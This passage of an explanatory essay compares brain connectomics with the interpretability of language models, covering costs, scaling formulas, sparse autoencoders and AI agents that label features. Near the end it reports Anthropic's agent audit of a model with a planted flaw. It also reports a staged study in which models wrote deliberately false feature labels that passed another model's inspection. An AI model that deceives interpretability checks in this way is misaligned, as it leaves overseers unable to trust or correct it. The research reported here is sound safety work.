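E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation where Payne works, wants to make several stages cheaper at once with a method called PRISM. Its researchers use viruses to make each neuron produce a random selection from 18 proteins, which serves as a barcode. They then swell the tissue in a gel so that an ordinary light microscope can show much finer detail, and stain each protein in turn. If software loses track of an axon at a damaged spot, it can search for the same barcode on the other side.

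In a test on mouse hippocampus, the barcodes made automatic tracing eight times more accurate than tracing with a single colour. The sample was about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, and a whole mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger. Eighteen proteins allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 barcodes, so an average of about 270 neurons would share each barcode in a whole mouse brain. The viruses also have to reach nearly every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a promising one, delivered through the bloodstream, that reaches 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

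In December 2024 Payne predicted that connectomes would become 100 times cheaper and that a mouse connectome "could happen in just five years". This is E11 Bio's forecast for its own technology, and the best measured support for it so far is the eightfold gain in accuracy.

### BRAIN CONNECTS and the Harvard grants

NIH launched BRAIN CONNECTS in 2023 to develop these methods, with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. Its teams planned to map samples of up to 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 percent of a mouse brain. One of the projects mapping a sample of that size, led by the Allen Institute, uses two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain on the same five-year schedule would take 40 to 50 of these microscopes.

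Another project, a $33 million effort led from Harvard, aimed to map 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus and surrounding tissue. Ila Fiete, an MIT neuroscientist on the project, said the goal had been to show that "shortly we can scale up to the whole-mouse-brain level". In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two grants that supported the work when it terminated or froze more than $3.2 billion in federal research funding for Harvard. The grants had provided $3.3 million and $1.1 million the year before, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. Harvard offered to work with researchers to replace up to 80 percent of lost grant money until June 2026. Later in 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues wrote that the technical work seemed to be continuing without NIH support.

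Wellcome recommends aiming for a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years. In 2024 it funded a Cambridge project whose title includes "from the first vertebrate connectomes to the mouse and beyond", according to Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology*. Wellcome also says that scientists will need many smaller maps, combined with activity recordings or molecular labels, to get the most from a complete one, so demand for brain maps may keep growing even though brains stay the same size.

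### When the system grows too

A cancelled grant delays a mouse connectome, but the brain doesn't get larger in the meantime. With AI models, researchers can map more every year and still fall behind. Suppose the amount they can map doubles every T_m months and the size of the system doubles every T_s months. If their map covers a share c₀ of the system today, the share it covers after t months is

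c(t) = c₀ · 2^(t/T_m − t/T_s)

The first term in the exponent is the number of times mapping capacity has doubled, and the second is the number of times the system has. In a hypothetical case where capacity doubles every 12 months and the system every 6, coverage halves each year, because capacity doubles once while the system doubles twice. A map that initially covered 40 percent of the system would cover 20 percent after one year and 5 percent after three.

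For a mouse brain, the second term is zero. Going from one cubic millimetre to 500 takes about nine doublings, or nine years if capacity doubles annually. The gap is larger if only neurons with proofread axons count, because MICrONS had 1,433 of those in its 2025 release and reaching 70 million would take nearly 16 doublings.

"Size" is harder to define for a language model. The number of parameters is the obvious measure, but companies rarely publish it for their best models, and it may not track the difficulty of explaining them. Extra parameters might mostly store more facts in the same way, in which case a model twice as large would need few new explanations. A model can also become harder to explain without growing, if people start using it for day-long tasks instead of short answers. For safety, the most relevant measure would be the number of different mechanisms that can change what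 the model does, but nobody knows how to count them. The formula can therefore show which growth rates matter, but it can't yet forecast coverage.

It also treats mapping capacity as independent of the size of the model, which may be too pessimistic. To make the first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind used about 15 percent as much computing as it took to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models they mapped. If mapping keeps needing the same fraction of the computing used for training, a company can keep its coverage constant by devoting that fraction to mapping each new model, and the two doubling times are then equal.

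It is unclear whether 15 percent is enough. The first Gemma Scope covered every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models but only a few layers of the largest, which has 27 billion parameters. The team stored about 22 petabytes of activations and trained hundreds of billions of dictionary parameters. Less than a year and a half later, Gemma Scope 2 used about five times as much storage, although the largest model in the new family is no bigger. Much of the increase came from mapping the models more thoroughly.

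### Starting again with each model

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found that the top model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. Gemma Scope 2 appeared about nine months after the Gemma 3 models it describes. Anthropic published a feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet 11 weeks after releasing the model, but released Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month after that.

Seven weeks is too strict a deadline, since people keep using models after better ones come out. Developers can also start mapping a model before they release it, as Anthropic did when it audited Opus 4.6. But if researchers have to start from nothing with each new model, they will never accumulate decades of work on one subject, as biologists have on the worm and the fly.

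How much of a map researchers can keep for a new model depends on how that model was made. Companies often turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further. In 2024 Connor Kissane and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on base models also worked on the chat versions. The SAEs worked well for Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model but badly for the first Gemma 2B, whose parameters had changed more than usual during the extra training.

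A dictionary that still reconstructs activations well after a model is trained further could miss what that training added. This is a serious gap because safety researchers often want to find these additions. They can look for them with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on both the original and the further-trained model, which shows which features the two share. But in 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues found that the standard crosscoder wrongly marked many shared features as belonging only to the further-trained chat model.

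When a company trains a new model from scratch, much less carries over. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT-2 that were trained identically except for their random starting parameters. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had a close counterpart in the other versions. An atlas of neurons like Goodfire's would therefore need new labels for most neurons after each training run from scratch, even if the neurons were easy to interpret. Some knowledge should survive, such as which kinds of feature to expect and which experiments reveal them. By contrast, every new mouse has the same cell types, so a cell-type atlas made in 2023 will still be useful to biologists in 2040.

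### Leaving the work to AI agents

People can't map models by hand fast enough to keep up. At three hours for each attribution graph, one person would need a year and a half to study 1,000 short prompts. The usual reply is that AI will do the mapping. If mapping gets faster as models get better, mapping capacity might grow as fast as the models do.

Labelling features is already cheap. In 2024 Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, estimated that an open model could label 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300, or less than a tenth of a cent each. They put the cost of earlier methods at around $200,000. Proofreading an average mouse neuron would cost about $30 at a wage of $10 an hour.

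The labels are cheap, but they can be inaccurate. In 2023 Jing Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates, even among the explanations that had scored best. They also found little evidence that the neurons had the effects the explanations implied. Goodfire's tests suggest that labelling has since improved, though the most demanding of those tests covered only strong activations.

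Agents have also made progress on research tasks. In July 2025 Anthropic described an agent that used interpretability and other tools to investigate a model with a planted flaw. A single investigation found the flaw 13 percent of the time, and the rate rose to 42 percent when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Models have improved a great deal since then, so today's agents would probably do better. However, Anthropic knew which answers were right because it had planted the flaw. With an ordinary model, someone would have to work out which of the agents' conflicting reports to believe.

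As labels take less work to produce, checking them becomes the bottleneck. Suppose agents label a million features, and people check 1,000 at random and find 50 wrong. They can estimate fairly confidently that between 3.5 and 6.5 percent of all the labels are wrong. But they don't know which of the unchecked labels are wrong, and about 50,000 bad labels remain in the map.

Connectome researchers have a similar problem, but they can often recognise an error without knowing the right answer. If a traced cell has two cell bodies, for example, the tracing is wrong, and a barcode that changes partway along an axon also suggests an error. The closest equivalent in a language model is to test whether a feature's label correctly predicts what happens when researchers change the feature. Software can run millions of these tests, but people still have to choose tests that a vague or misleading label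 would fail.

Developers who use a model to label features may also have to consider that the labels are deliberately misleading. In 2025 Simon Lermen and colleagues gave language models a reason to hide what certain features did. The models wrote false labels that scored about as well as honest ones and passed another model's inspection. The experiment was staged, so it doesn't show that models do this in ordinary use. But developers who rely on a model to map itself or its successor would be wise to have a different model check the labels, using activations that the first model wasn't given.
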